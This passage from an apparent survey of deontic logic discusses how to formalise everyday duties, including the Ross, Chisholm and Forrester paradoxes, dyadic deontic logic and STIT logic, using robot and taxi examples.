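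Some vagueness is also useful. Allen says a drafter may want it in order to reach a political compromise, to keep decisions flexible, or to delegate or postpone them. He counts a statement as well drafted if any uncertainty in it is deliberate. Allen and Saxon, in *Exploring Computer-Aided Generation of Questions for Normalizing Legal Rules*, therefore require the drafter to indicate where the structure of a rule should be precise and where it should not. The depot's manager might prefer "in reasonable condition" to "95%" so that staff can accept a battery at 94%.

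### Matching what the speaker meant

A writer who has to choose one reading may choose the wrong one. *Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon, 1991) describes a British pension for people who were already over pensionable age, 65 for men and 60 for women, on 5 July 1948. An expert asked about it in August 1978 might have said that it was for men over 95 and women over 90. A program that encoded those ages would have been correct for less than a year, because eligibility depends on a person's date of birth.

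Something similar may have happened in Allen and Engholm's main example, a New York law that requires consumer contracts to be in plain language. In the draft they used, a business that breaks the law owes the consumer "actual damages sustained plus fifty dollars", and a later sentence exempts businesses that tried in good faith to comply from "these penalties". In their normalised version, a business that tried in good faith owes nothing. But the final statute, which they regard as having essentially the same structure, uses "penalty" for the fifty dollars and not for the damages, so a consumer could still recover damages from that business. If the legislature had meant this from the start, the normalised version is clear but gets the rule wrong.

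The depot's formula has a similar problem. The manager presumably meant that either option is acceptable. O(r ∨ p) does not guarantee this, since it is also true if, in every ideal alternative, the robot returns the battery and does not pay. Paying and keeping the battery would then be a violation. The manager would have to add P(r ∧ ¬p) and P(p ∧ ¬r), which permit the robot to do either one without the other.

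One argument for modal logic is that its operators stay closer to what people mean. In *Modal Constructions in Sociological Arguments*, Pólos, Hannan and Hsu (2009) complain that many formal versions of sociological theories lose the insights that made the theories attractive. They blame a mismatch between the theories and ordinary first-order logic, which has the same trouble with beliefs as with knowledge in McCarthy's telephone example. A modal operator for belief avoids this trouble, but the one they choose fits the English word less well in another respect, because it implies that people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which nobody does.

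Philosophers disagree about how to judge such a fit. *Criteria for logical formalization* criticises M. Baumgartner and T. Lampert for treating formalisation as a kind of semantic analysis, and argues that the criteria need not depend on the truth conditions of formulas. One can also judge the fit by comparing inferences. For example, one could ask the manager whether a robot that has taken a battery thereby has a duty to return it or pay, even if it should never have taken the battery. If the manager says yes, he or she needs narrow scope.

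The manager may never have thought about that case, and then there is no earlier meaning for the formula to match. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had an account of precision that allows for this. He used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one, and in 1950 he gave four criteria for a good replacement:

- It is similar enough to the old concept to take its place in most cases.
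- It has exact rules of use.
- It is fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems.
- It is as simple as the other criteria allow.

Carnap did not require a precise concept to closely match the everyday concept it replaces. His example was the zoologists' concept of a fish, which excludes whales and other animals that people used to call fish. Zoologists accepted the mismatch because they could say much more about the animals in the narrower group.

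By these criteria, the O of SDL is exact and simple, and it is similar enough to "ought" for many everyday rules. Edmonds's complaint is mostly about fruitfulness. SDL has infinitely many theorems, but he wants results that people did not know before they wrote the formulas. Later philosophers have pointed out that fruitfulness and similarity are in tension, and some call this a paradox of adequate formalisation. A formula is of little use if it only repeats what the manager already had in mind, but if it adds a lot, it may no longer be about the manager's rule.

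Carnap also wanted people to first explain informally, with examples, which uses of the old word they meant. At the depot, this would mean going through situations A and B with the manager, who could then write an unambiguous rule in English: "A robot that has taken a battery then has a duty, which it can meet either by returning the battery or by paying." The formulas would still have helped, because comparing them is a systematic way to find the situations worth asking about.

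### Several meanings of "ought"

So far O has stood for a single notion of duty, but "must" and "ought" have several meanings. In "Deontic Diversity", Hansson proposes that logicians stop looking for the one correct logic of "ought" and use formal tools to separate its meanings (in Cariani, Grossi and colleagues, 2014, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the proceedings of the 2014 DEON conference). Where he can, he identifies a logical principle that holds for one meaning and fails for another.

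One such principle is agglomeration, Op ∧ Oq → O(p ∧ q), a theorem of SDL. In Hansson's example, Alice has promised a kidney to her sister and another to her brother if they ever need one, and then both do. She has a duty to each of them, but no duty to give away both kidneys. Agglomeration therefore fails for prima facie duties like these, which other considerations can override. Hansson does accept it for what one person ought to do all things considered, if the answer is meant to guide that person's actions.

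Even a duty that no other duty outweighs may fail to guide action, because the agent may be unable to fulfil it. Hansson imagines a spendthrift who has a large debt due today and no money. A moralist insists that he should pay. The spendthrift agrees that this is his duty, but asks what he should do instead, given that he can't. Hansson would use one operator for the "should" that states the duty and another for the "should" that guides action. A robot that must return a battery or pay for it is in the same position if it has lost the battery and has no money. Its duty remains, but an engineer programming the robot's next move needs the "must" that guides action.

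Hansson also separates basic duties from derived ones. He imagines a bank janitor whose boss orders him to fetch a box of money and carry it to another office. The janitor knows he will probably run off with the money once he has it. He has a duty to fetch and deliver the box, but it is doubtful that he has a duty simply to fetch it. The rule that whatever follows from a duty is also a duty fails for basic duties but holds for derived ones, which include such consequences by definition.

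Finally, some duties depend on what the agent knows. For these, Hansson suggests Op → KOp, where K means "the agent knows that", or a weaker version in which the agent either knows of the duty or ought to know of it. Suppose a robot's sensor fails, so the robot doesn't know it is still carrying a battery. It has an objective duty to return the battery or pay, but it has this duty in the subjective sense only if it ought to have checked.

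Hansson concludes that some long-running disputes about axioms may arise because people mean different things. His evidence is a set of short examples and his own judgements about them, and others may judge the janitor example differently. Several of the distinctions are also older than the formulas. The philosopher W. D. Ross separated prima facie duties from overall ones in 1930, in ordinary prose. The formulas add a quick test, since two people who disagree about agglomeration can ask whether they are both talking about duties that other duties can override.

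The test doesn't work for every distinction. SDL uses O both for general rules, such as "You must pay back money that you borrow", and for norms about one situation, such as "You must leave this room immediately". Hansson considers this a troublesome confusion, but he knows of no single principle that holds for all norms of one kind and none of the other. Each new operator also gives the people who share the language another symbol to learn.

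### Being understood

A formula can be correct and still hard to check. Routen and Bench-Capon take an example from the UK's Housing Act 1985, which defines a secure tenancy in one subsection and makes the definition subject to exceptions in several other places. A programmer can fold all the exceptions into one complete rule, but that rule is hard to compare with the Act or update when Parliament changes a section. Routen and Bench-Capon argue that a formal version can instead keep the Act's layout if it includes rules about other rules.

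Allen and Engholm tested whether normalised English is easier to understand. Lawyers, law students and lay people answered ten questions about the New York law, half of each group using the original wording and half the normalised version. In early results from 89 people, all three groups were about 80% more accurate with the normalised version and took no longer. But the people who used it had first read a memorandum about normalisation, with practice exercises, which the others saw only after the test, so some of the improvement may come from the practice.

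Both versions were also in English, so the results are evidence for clear structure but not for deontic formulas. A later section describes experiments on whether different people choose the same formula for the same rule.

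## What the paradoxes show about formalising everyday duties

The depot's manager could choose among four readings of one rule. For some other everyday duties, every translation into standard deontic logic (SDL) has a consequence that hardly anybody accepts. These cases are the paradoxes of deontic logic. They arise when somebody translates acceptable English sentences into SDL and derives something absurd, even though SDL itself is consistent. Alf Ross (1941), Roderick Chisholm (1963) and James Forrester (1984) published three of the best known.

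### A duty to mail the letter or burn it

Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, observed that the command "Mail the letter" does not seem to entail "Mail the letter or burn it". In SDL, the corresponding inference about duties is valid. If m stands for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn the letter", then O(m) entails O(m ∨ b), meaning that a duty to mail the letter entails a duty to mail it or burn it.

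1. Om. You ought to mail the letter.
2. m → (m ∨ b). This is a theorem of propositional logic.
3. O(m → (m ∨ b)). From line 2, by necessitation.
4. Om → O(m ∨ b). From line 3, by axiom K.
5. O(m ∨ b). From lines 1 and 4.

In possible-worlds semantics, "You ought to mail the letter" implies "You ought to mail the letter or burn it", because if you mail the letter in every ideal alternative, then "you mail it or burn it" is also true in every one. The inference doesn't permit burning the letter, which may still be forbidden. But in English, the second sentence suggests that burning it would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that somebody who burns the letter could claim to have done at least one required thing, since burning it fulfils O(m ∨ b), the obligation to mail or burn it.

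Many philosophers reply that line 5 is true but misleading. Cariani's survey *Deontic Logic and Natural Language* quotes Ralph Wedgwood's version of this defence. A speaker who knows that you ought to mail the letter, but says only that you ought to mail it or burn it, has said less than they could have. Listeners assume the speaker had a reason for this, so they take burning the letter to be an option.

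Cariani argues that the suggestion does not behave like one that listeners work out in this way, and prefers a meaning for "ought" that makes line 5 false. But if a duty required every way of fulfilling it to be permissible, "You ought to take good care of yourself" would be false, because you could do that with stolen medicine. Cariani therefore ranks broad alternatives, such as mailing the letter and burning it, instead of complete worlds. A bad alternative can then make the "or" sentence false, while a bad way of taking care of yourself need not count against that duty.

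### Tea or coffee

A host who says "You may have tea or coffee" normally means that you may have tea and that you may have coffee. Philosophers call this free-choice permission. SDL does not capture it, because P(tea ∨ coffee) is true even if only one of the drinks is permissible, as von Wright assumed in 1951.

An obvious repair is to add the principle P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq). The result is a disaster:

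1. P(tea). You may have tea.
2. P(tea ∨ arson). If you have tea in some ideal alternative, then "you have tea or commit arson" is true there too.
3. P(arson). From line 2, by the new principle.

A single permission would make everything permissible. Staying within SDL means writing P(tea) ∧ P(coffee), with "and" where the host said "or", much as the depot's manager needed two separate permissions.

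The free choice principle would also make Ross's conclusion worse. By axiom D, O(m ∨ b) implies P(m ∨ b), and free choice would then yield Pb, a permission to burn the letter. The linguist Kai von Fintel uses this connection to defend SDL's inference. He argues that if listeners hear a free choice in "mail it or burn it", the trouble comes from "or", and the logic of "ought" need not change. Cariani replies that free choice arises with all kinds of modal words, whereas Ross's effect is much weaker when "must" expresses a conclusion from evidence. For example, "The letter must be in the drawer, so it must be in the drawer or on the shelf" sounds pointless, but not clearly wrong.

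The philosopher Melissa Fusco explains both effects together, partly by giving "or" a new meaning. On her account, as Cariani describes it, an "or" inside a duty keeps only the options that actually come true. If you are going to burn the letter, "You ought to mail it or burn it" amounts to "You ought to burn it", which is false even though you ought to mail it. Her O is close to SDL's, and her main change is to ∨.

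### Murdering gently

Forrester's paradox concerns a duty that applies only to wrongdoers. Most people would agree that Smith ought not to murder Jones, and that if he does murder him, he ought to do it gently. Let k stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently".

1. O¬k. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. k → Og. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. k. Smith murders Jones.
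4. Og. From lines 2 and 3.
5. Og → Ok. A gentle murder is a murder, so g → k holds in every world, and necessitation and K apply to it.
6. Ok. From lines 4 and 5.
7. ¬O¬k. From line 6, by axiom D. This contradicts line 1.

Forrester's puzzle improves on the Good Samaritan paradox, which Arthur Prior published in 1958. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, and one writes this as O(h ∧ r), it follows that Smith ought to have been robbed. An easy way to avoid this is to write r ∧ Oh, which leaves the robbery outside the duty. Forrester used the adverb "gently" to block this solution. Nobody can murder gently without murdering, so taking the murder out of the duty would leave nothing in it.

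Another option is to give the duty wide scope, O(k → g), so that line 4 no longer follows. But this formula adds nothing, because O¬k already implies it, along with O(k → ¬g).

*The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin 2023) sets out a version that starts from O(k → g) and reaches line 2 through an extra principle, O(p → q) → (p → Oq). Joaquin lists this among the standard principles of deontic logic, but SDL does not contain it, and adding it would make whatever happens obligatory. With p in place of q, the principle becomes O(p → p) → (p → Op). Since p → p is a theorem, so is O(p → p), and p → Op follows. If Smith murders Jones, it would then follow directly that he ought to, whether gently or not. The version that starts from k → Og is therefore a fairer test of SDL.

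Joaquin thinks the paradox is badly formulated. Following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who called it the deepest paradox of deontic logic, he holds that duties to act concern imperatives, such as "Smith, do not murder Jones", and not statements. "A gentle murder is a murder" is a statement of fact, and he denies that any principle leads from such a fact to a duty. His counterexample is a woman who cleans her room whenever it is dirty. Even if her room ought to be dirty, it does not follow that she ought to clean it. But this example does not affect SDL, which carries a duty over from p to q only if q follows necessarily from p, and the woman's habit is not a necessity. Joaquin also accepts that "Amanda, go and clean your room" entails "Amanda, go to your room". By the same reasoning, "Smith, murder Jones and be gentle about it" seems to entail "Smith, murder Jones", so switching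 to imperatives does not obviously remove the problem.

### Chisholm's four sentences

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm had already found a puzzle that does not depend on adverbs or on the word "or". It consists of four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes to help, he also tells them that he is coming.
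3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when another obligation has been violated. Duties to pay a fine, apologise or repair damage are other examples. Jones's situation is ordinary, so the four sentences seem to be consistent. They also seem to be independent, meaning that none follows from the others. A faithful translation should preserve both properties.

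Let h stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". Sentences 1 and 4 become Oh and ¬h. The obligation operator O can take wide or narrow scope in each of sentences 2 and 3, so there are four possible formalisations.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | The four formulas contradict each other |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
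| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1, and sentence 2 from sentence 4 |

The top row keeps closest to the English word order. Its contradiction takes three steps:

1. From Oh and O(h → t), axiom K yields Ot.
2. From ¬h and ¬h → O¬t, ordinary logic yields O¬t.
3. By axiom D, Ot implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts O¬t.

The other rows fail because a conditional written with → is true whenever its first part is false. Jones goes in every ideal alternative, so Oh implies both O(¬h → ¬t) and O(¬h → t), and the first formula therefore does not express the advice to keep quiet. Similarly, h → Ot and h → O¬t are both true because Jones stays at home.

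This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use SDL for agents, because a rule with a penalty has the same form. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) restates the puzzle for two agents, one of whom must punish the other for disobeying. In the taxi example, a taxi ought to keep to the speed limit. It ought to be that if the taxi keeps to the limit, the city does not fine it. If the taxi breaks the limit, the city ought to fine it. When the taxi speeds, the formulas in the top row imply that the city both ought to fine it and ought not to.

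Giving up axiom D removes the formal contradiction, but the rest of SDL still combines Ot and O¬t into O(t ∧ ¬t). Since everything follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* also objects that Jones does not face a dilemma. He has neglected one duty, and it is clear what he should do next.

One can also replace the arrow with a stronger conditional. Pigozzi and van der Torre consider □(h → Ot) and □(¬h → O¬t), where □ means "in every world". With Oh and ¬h, these formulas are consistent and independent. But they imply both Oh and O¬t, so in every ideal alternative Jones goes without telling anybody, which sentence 2 should rule out. In *On Chisholm’s Paradox*, Mott argues against the common conclusion that SDL's one-place operator is inadequate. He favours counterfactual conditionals, roughly "if Jones were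 not to go, he would have a duty not to tell them", but the unwanted duty O¬t still follows.

Logicians call results of this kind the "pragmatic oddity". In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, you promise to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't. Once you have broken the promise, it follows that you ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it.

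### Ranking worlds from best to worst

SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. Contrary-to-duty obligations concern differences among the non-ideal worlds, since some violations are worse than others and some leave a duty to make amends. Parent, in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, calls the two-way division too crude for this reason. The usual repair is dyadic deontic logic, which Bengt Hansson introduced in 1969. Its operator takes two statements. O(q | p), read "it ought to be that q, given p", is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p is true. An unconditional duty Oq is a duty given something trivially true, so q has to hold in the best worlds of all.

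Jones's situation needs four worlds:

| Rank | Jones goes | Jones tells them | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes | none |
| 2 | yes | no | tell them if you go |
| 3 | no | no | go |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes | go; don't tell them if you don't go |

Chisholm's sentences become Oh, O(t | h), O(¬t | ¬h) and ¬h. Jones goes in the best world, so Oh is true. The better of the two worlds where he goes is the one where he also tells them, so O(t | h) is true. The better of the two where he stays at home is the one where he keeps quiet, so O(¬t | ¬h) is true. If the actual world is the third one, ¬h is also true, so the four formulas are consistent.

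They are also independent, because a different ranking can make any one of the duties false while the other sentences stay true. For example, swapping the two worlds where Jones stays at home in the ranking makes O(¬t | ¬h) false, but Oh, O(t | h) and ¬h remain true.

The ranking places going unannounced second, above staying at home, but Chisholm's sentences do not require this. Cariani uses this order, as do Pigozzi and van der Torre in an equivalent example. Parent ranks one world above another when the norms violated in it are only some of those violated in the other. By that test, going unannounced is neither better nor worse than staying at home, because it violates a different norm. In Cariani's version, the neighbours are elderly people who need help with their taxes and are easily frightened by intruders. Someone who thinks an unannounced visit would harm them more than getting no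 help could rank going unannounced third or last, and all four sentences would still be true.

Forrester's paradox disappears in the same way. In the best worlds Smith murders nobody, and in the best of the worlds where he murders Jones, he does it gently, so O¬k and O(g | k) are both true and Ok is false. However, O(k | k) is always true, because the best k-worlds are all k-worlds. This has the odd result that, given that Smith murders Jones, it ought to be that he murders Jones. Ross's inference also remains valid, because "mail or burn" is true in every world where you mail the letter.

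### From a conditional duty to an actual one

The repair blocks a plausible inference. Jones does not go, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. It seems to follow that he ought not to tell them. Philosophers call this inference factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer Oq. It fails in the four-world ranking, where ¬h and O(¬t | ¬h) are true but O¬t is false, because Jones tells the neighbours in the best world.

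Dyadic deontic logic does allow deontic detachment, the inference from Op and O(q | p) to Oq. Jones ought to go, and given that he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, so he ought to tell them (Ot). He therefore has a duty to announce his visit even when he is about to spend the evening at home. Pigozzi and van der Torre consider the loss of factual detachment the main drawback of the dyadic account. They think the account represents the three duties well but does little to explain the violation of one of them.

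No logic that includes axiom D can allow both factual and deontic detachment without restriction, because Jones would then have a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to. In SDL, the writer chooses between them through the scope of the obligation operator. Narrow scope supports factual detachment, and wide scope supports deontic detachment. Loewer and Belzer say in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that logicians have responded to Chisholm with two quite different kinds of conditional-obligation operator, and that each captures only part of what "ought" means.

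People who reject factual detachment point out that Jones can still get up and go. As long as he can, he ought to go and ought to tell them, and planning to stay at home releases him from neither duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with Forrester's case. It is hard to accept that somebody acquires a duty to kill gently merely because they are going to commit a murder they could easily avoid. On the other side, a conditional duty is of little use if nobody can ever derive an actual duty from it.

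A common compromise allows the inference only when the condition is settled, meaning nobody can change it. Once the last bus has left and Jones cannot reach his neighbours, he ought not to tell them that he is coming. This works well for many penalties. A taxi that broke the speed limit yesterday cannot undo it, so it has an actual duty to pay the fine. The compromise works less well for a taxi that is planning its next trip, because the designer must decide which of its own future actions the taxi may treat as settled.

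José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed one of the most elaborate versions of this idea, with separate operators for ideal and actual duties. In their system, what is settled depends partly on what the agents have decided to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape. If you decide not to keep your promise, your actual duty is to apologise, even though you could still change your mind and keep it.

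Carmo and Jones also list nine requirements for a solution, including consistency, independence, the same logical form for both of Chisholm's conditionals, and no pragmatic oddity. Another is that the solution should work for examples that do not involve time or action. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot supplied one about a holiday cottage. There ought to be no dog; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign; if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign; and there is a dog. Adding dates to the formulas helps with Chisholm's example about Jones, or with a fine that follows an offence, but not with the cottage, where the rules about the dog and the sign apply at the same moment. Other logicians give up ranked worlds and build their systems around factual detachment. A later section describes their rule-based logics.

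### "If" as a restriction on "ought"

Linguists and philosophers of language have a different objection to the dyadic operator. Anyone who understands "if" and "ought" understands "If Iris is tired, she ought to take a nap", so the meaning of the sentence should come from the meanings of those two words. O(nap | tired) treats the combination as a single unit, like an idiom. Cariani agrees with this criticism and adds that every modal word would need its own two-place operator, including "may" in "If you have the permit, you may fix your sidewalk".

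The linguist Angelika Kratzer has given the most influential answer. In her theory, "ought", "may" and "must" all work on a set of relevant worlds, which the context supplies together with a ranking. An "if" clause narrows this set rather than joining two statements, and "ought" then selects the best of the remaining worlds. In Jones's case, this gives the same results as the dyadic ranking, but the method applies to any modal word. Cariani writes that defenders of dyadic operators lost the argument about what the English sentences mean, but that the winning theory adopted their main idea.

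In Kratzer's theory, "if" only narrows the set of worlds that "ought" works on. As a result, "Jones does not go" and "If he does not go, he ought not to tell them" do not entail "He ought not to tell them". This is surprising because the argument looks exactly like modus ponens, the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", which logicians have long treated as one of the safest in logic. Cariani says that researchers began to emphasise this feature of the theory only when they applied it to the old paradoxes.

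The linguistic work has also made some simple solutions harder to defend, such as answering Chisholm by rejecting only deontic detachment. Catharine Saint Croix and Richmond Thomason found a version of the paradox that doesn't use it. Suppose you ought to go and help your neighbours, and if you don't go, you ought to apologise. If you don't go, factual detachment gives you a duty to apologise. Agglomeration then combines the two duties into a duty both to go and to apologise, which is the pragmatic oddity again. Saint Croix and Thomason, and separately Malte Willer, suggest that learning "you don't go" changes the context, so that "you ought to go" is no longer acceptable in its earlier sense.

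A puzzle about miners shows a limit of fixed rankings. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. It seems right that we ought to block neither shaft, but also that if the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and if they are in B, we ought to block B.

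No fixed ranking of the worlds makes all three duties true. Suppose that in all the best worlds we block neither shaft. If the miners are in A in one of these worlds, it is also among the best worlds where the miners are in A, because no world is better. We block neither shaft in it, so it is not true that given A, we ought to block A. The same argument works for B. Cariani concludes that the ranking has to change with the information in the "if" clause. This matters for any agent that must act on incomplete information, such as a rescue robot.

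### Discoveries or products of the notation

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this work has achieved. Some hold that the paradoxes are discoveries about "if", "or" and "ought" that ordinary prose had hidden. Cariani thinks it undeniable that the linguistic research has substantially deepened understanding of Chisholm's paradox. Others see the paradoxes as products of an artificial notation, and Joaquin's argument about Forrester is an example of this view. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that people usually dismiss the paradoxes as consequences of the simplifications in traditional deontic logic, and typically attribute Ross's paradox to the way "or" works in natural language.

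One way to decide is to see how far each paradox also arises in plain English. Ross's hardly does. Nobody who is told to mail a letter concludes that they ought to mail it or burn it, so the absurd conclusion comes from SDL. In the tea and coffee puzzle, however, people routinely draw the free-choice conclusion, and it took a derivation to show that they cannot be following a general rule that also fits the rest of SDL.

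In Chisholm's case, three of the four formalisations make a sentence redundant because of the arrow, which was already known to fit "if" badly, so that part of the paradox has nothing to do with duties. But the conflict in the top row can be stated without symbols. Jones ought to go, and he ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, so he ought to tell them. But he is not going, and people who are not going ought not to say they are, so he ought not to tell them. Both arguments sound good, and someone writing rules in English can easily rely on one in one paragraph and the other in the next.

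The problem of duties for wrongdoers is also much older than the notation, so the notation cannot have created it. Sanskrit commentators on the Vedas debated how scripture could forbid all violence and yet prescribe a ritual for people who want to kill an enemy. The notation added a way to show which combinations of assumptions cannot all be true.

Dignum takes a middle position. He values the paradoxes for alerting him to hard problems in agent research, but concedes in his dialogue with Sonenberg that the proposed logics are "still riddled with paradoxes" and did not directly solve those problems. One of the problems is how to describe a procedure for situations that nobody can fully foresee. Chisholm's puzzle is a small case of this, since whoever writes the procedure has to say what people should do after somebody has skipped a step.

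Chisholm's four-page paper has the inferential power that Edmonds asks of formal work. It showed in a few lines of proof that a well-understood logic could not express four ordinary sentences, which was not obvious. Many later papers have a weaker claim to that power. According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, the contrary-to-duty examples are always the first benchmark for a new deontic logic, and the literature is full of purported solutions. They add that some deontic logicians now doubt whether the field needs more research on these examples.

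## Logics of what an agent ought to do

The obligation operator O in standard deontic logic (SDL) doesn't specify an agent or a time. Edmonds objected to the lack of a time, and Fasli added the parties' names to her operator.

An example from the philosopher Peter Geach shows why the missing agent matters. Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred. In SDL, it follows that if it ought to be that Fred dances with Ginger, then it ought to be that Ginger dances with Fred, and vice versa. But if Fred has promised Ginger a dance and she has promised him nothing, he can have an obligation to dance with her without her having one to dance with him.

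The best-known logic that deals with both omissions is STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in 1988 to describe agents who make choices while the future is still open.

### Moments, histories and choices

A STIT model is a tree of moments that branches towards the future, because more than one thing can still happen, but not towards the past. A history is one complete path through the tree. Whether "the taxi will stop" is true at a moment may depend on the history, so formulas are true or false relative to a moment and a history.

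At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories passing through that moment into groups that don't overlap (a partition). The agent chooses one group, but chance and other agents determine which history in it comes about. The formula [a stit: p], "agent a sees to it that p", is true on a history if p is true on every history in the group that a has chosen there. *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (Herzig and Schwarzentruber, 2008) also states the condition that agents are independent, meaning that whatever each agent chooses, at least one history fits all their choices, so no agent can make another's choice impossible.

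Suppose taxis a and b are driving towards each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each can drive on or swerve, but there is only one direction to swerve in, so they avoid a collision only if exactly one swerves. The philosopher John Horty uses this case with human drivers, and gives a history the value 1 if there is no collision and 0 if there is one.

| | b swerves | b drives on |
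|---|---|---|
| a swerves | h1: collision, value 0 | h2: no collision, value 1 |
| a drives on | h3: no collision, value 1 | h4: collision, value 0 |

Taxi a chooses between the rows, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, and taxi b chooses between the columns, {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. On h2, taxi a sees to it that it swerves, because it swerves on both histories in its row. But it does not see to it that there is no collision, because there is a collision on h1. Neither does taxi b, because its column includes h4, where there is also a collision. Only the two taxis together see to it that there is no collision, because their choices leave only h2.

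SDL cannot distinguish what taxi a does from what the pair does. But the definition of "seeing to it" requires a guarantee, which is stricter than the ordinary idea of doing something. In his review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Paul McNamara imagines somebody who shoots and hits a person, although a random gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. The shot did not guarantee the hit, so the shooter did not "see to it" that the victim was hit, a result that McNamara says "smacks of getting away with murder".

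### The gambling problem

"Ought" can evaluate a state of affairs or require an action, and Skibra (2022) notes that this difference has long interested moral philosophers. An obvious way to connect the two is to define "Anne ought to pay" as "it ought to be that Anne sees to it that she pays", written O[a stit: p]. In Horty's version of STIT ("sees to it that") logic, Op ("it ought to be that p") is true at a moment if p is true on all the best histories that pass through that moment.

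Horty rejects this definition because of a bet. An agent has $5 and can either keep it or stake it on a coin toss. Winning leaves the agent with $10, losing leaves nothing, and only the money matters. The agent bets and wins in the best history, so it ought to be that the agent sees to it that he or she bets. But hardly anyone would say that the agent ought to bet. Bartha (2002), in another review also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, points out that the conclusion is doubly strange because it follows whatever the odds are.

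Bartha and McNamara each object to the example. Bartha observes that if the bookmaker's money counts as much as the gambler's, all the outcomes are equally good and the problem disappears. He suggests replacing the bet with a decision about research that could provide cheap energy or cause a nuclear disaster. McNamara's objection, which is harder to avoid, is that the argument assumes that whatever is necessary for an ideal outcome ought to be the case. Many philosophers reject this assumption because of Ross's paradox, and they could block the conclusion about the bet in the same way.

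Horty's own solution, published in *Agency and obligation* (1996) and developed in his 2001 book, compares choices instead of histories. With finitely many choices, the definition has four steps:

1. Hold fixed what all the other agents do. One choice is then at least as good as another if every history it still allows is at least as good as every history the other still allows.
2. A choice weakly dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do. It strongly dominates the other if the reverse is not also true.
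3. A choice is optimal if none of the agent's other choices strongly dominates it.
4. Agent a ought to see to it that p, written ⊙[a stit: p], if every optimal choice guarantees p.

An agent who bets ends up with $10 or nothing, and one who keeps the money always has $5. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal and the agent has no duty to bet or to refrain.

The first step matters when other agents' choices affect the result. In an example from *Session 10* (2019), a course page from Ruhr University Bochum, a student can study or slack, and an administrator chooses a hard or an easy examiner. Slacking with the easy examiner may turn out better than studying with the hard one, so studying is not better in every comparison of histories. But studying is better than slacking with either examiner, so the student ought to study.

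On the one-lane road, neither of taxi a's choices dominates the other, so a has no duty to swerve and no duty to drive on. But the two taxis, treated as one agent with four joint choices, ought to see to it that exactly one of them swerves. Horty also defines an "orthodox" ought, which judges a choice by what the other agents actually did. If both taxis drove on and collided, taxi a ought, in this sense, to have swerved. Distinguishing these senses of "ought" makes it clearer how someone who says "it should have swerved" and someone who replies "it did nothing wrong" may both be right.

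### Too few duties

Horty avoids probabilities because he thinks they are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other agents' choices. As a result, the dominance ought yields no duty to refrain from the bet even if the chance of winning is one in a million. McNamara gives the example of someone who has promised to be somewhere and can get there only by car. At any junction, another driver could choose to run a red light and kill them, which would be worse than staying at home. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, and the theory yields no duty to keep the promise. The same is true of most duties that involve other people.

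Some of SDL's problems also remain. If every optimal choice guarantees that you mail the letter, then every optimal choice guarantees that you mail it or burn it, so Ross's inference is valid for ⊙ too. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, reports an argument by Yuko Murakami that without operators for time or conditional duties, the dominance logic is essentially the same as SDL.

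Horty gives each history a single value that all agents share. Bartha objects that this leaves no room for conflicts between what is good for one agent and what is good for everybody. Shea-Blymyer describes a related system in which each agent has its own values, and applies it to a game. One player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. If both keep their shoes, each gets a value of 2, and if they exchange one shoe, each gets 3. Keeping both shoes is better for each player whatever the other does, so each ought to keep them, even though both would be better off if they both violated this duty.

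### Duties over time

Because the tree contains moments, duties can change as time passes. *Session 10* repeats an example of Horty's in which Anne ought to fly to her aunt, and had better call if she does not come. At the start, the best history is one in which she flies. Once she has stayed at home, only histories without the visit remain, and she calls in the best of these. By the same reasoning, Jones in Chisholm's example has a duty to keep quiet once it is too late for him to go.

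But under the dominance ought, anything that has become unavoidable also ought to be the case, because it is true on every remaining history. Shea-Blymyer gives the example of a rule that a cottage must have no fence. If a fence is now unavoidable, the dominance ought makes it obligatory, which contradicts the rule. The logic therefore cannot represent a duty that an agent can no longer fulfil, such as the debt that Hansson's spendthrift still owes but cannot pay.

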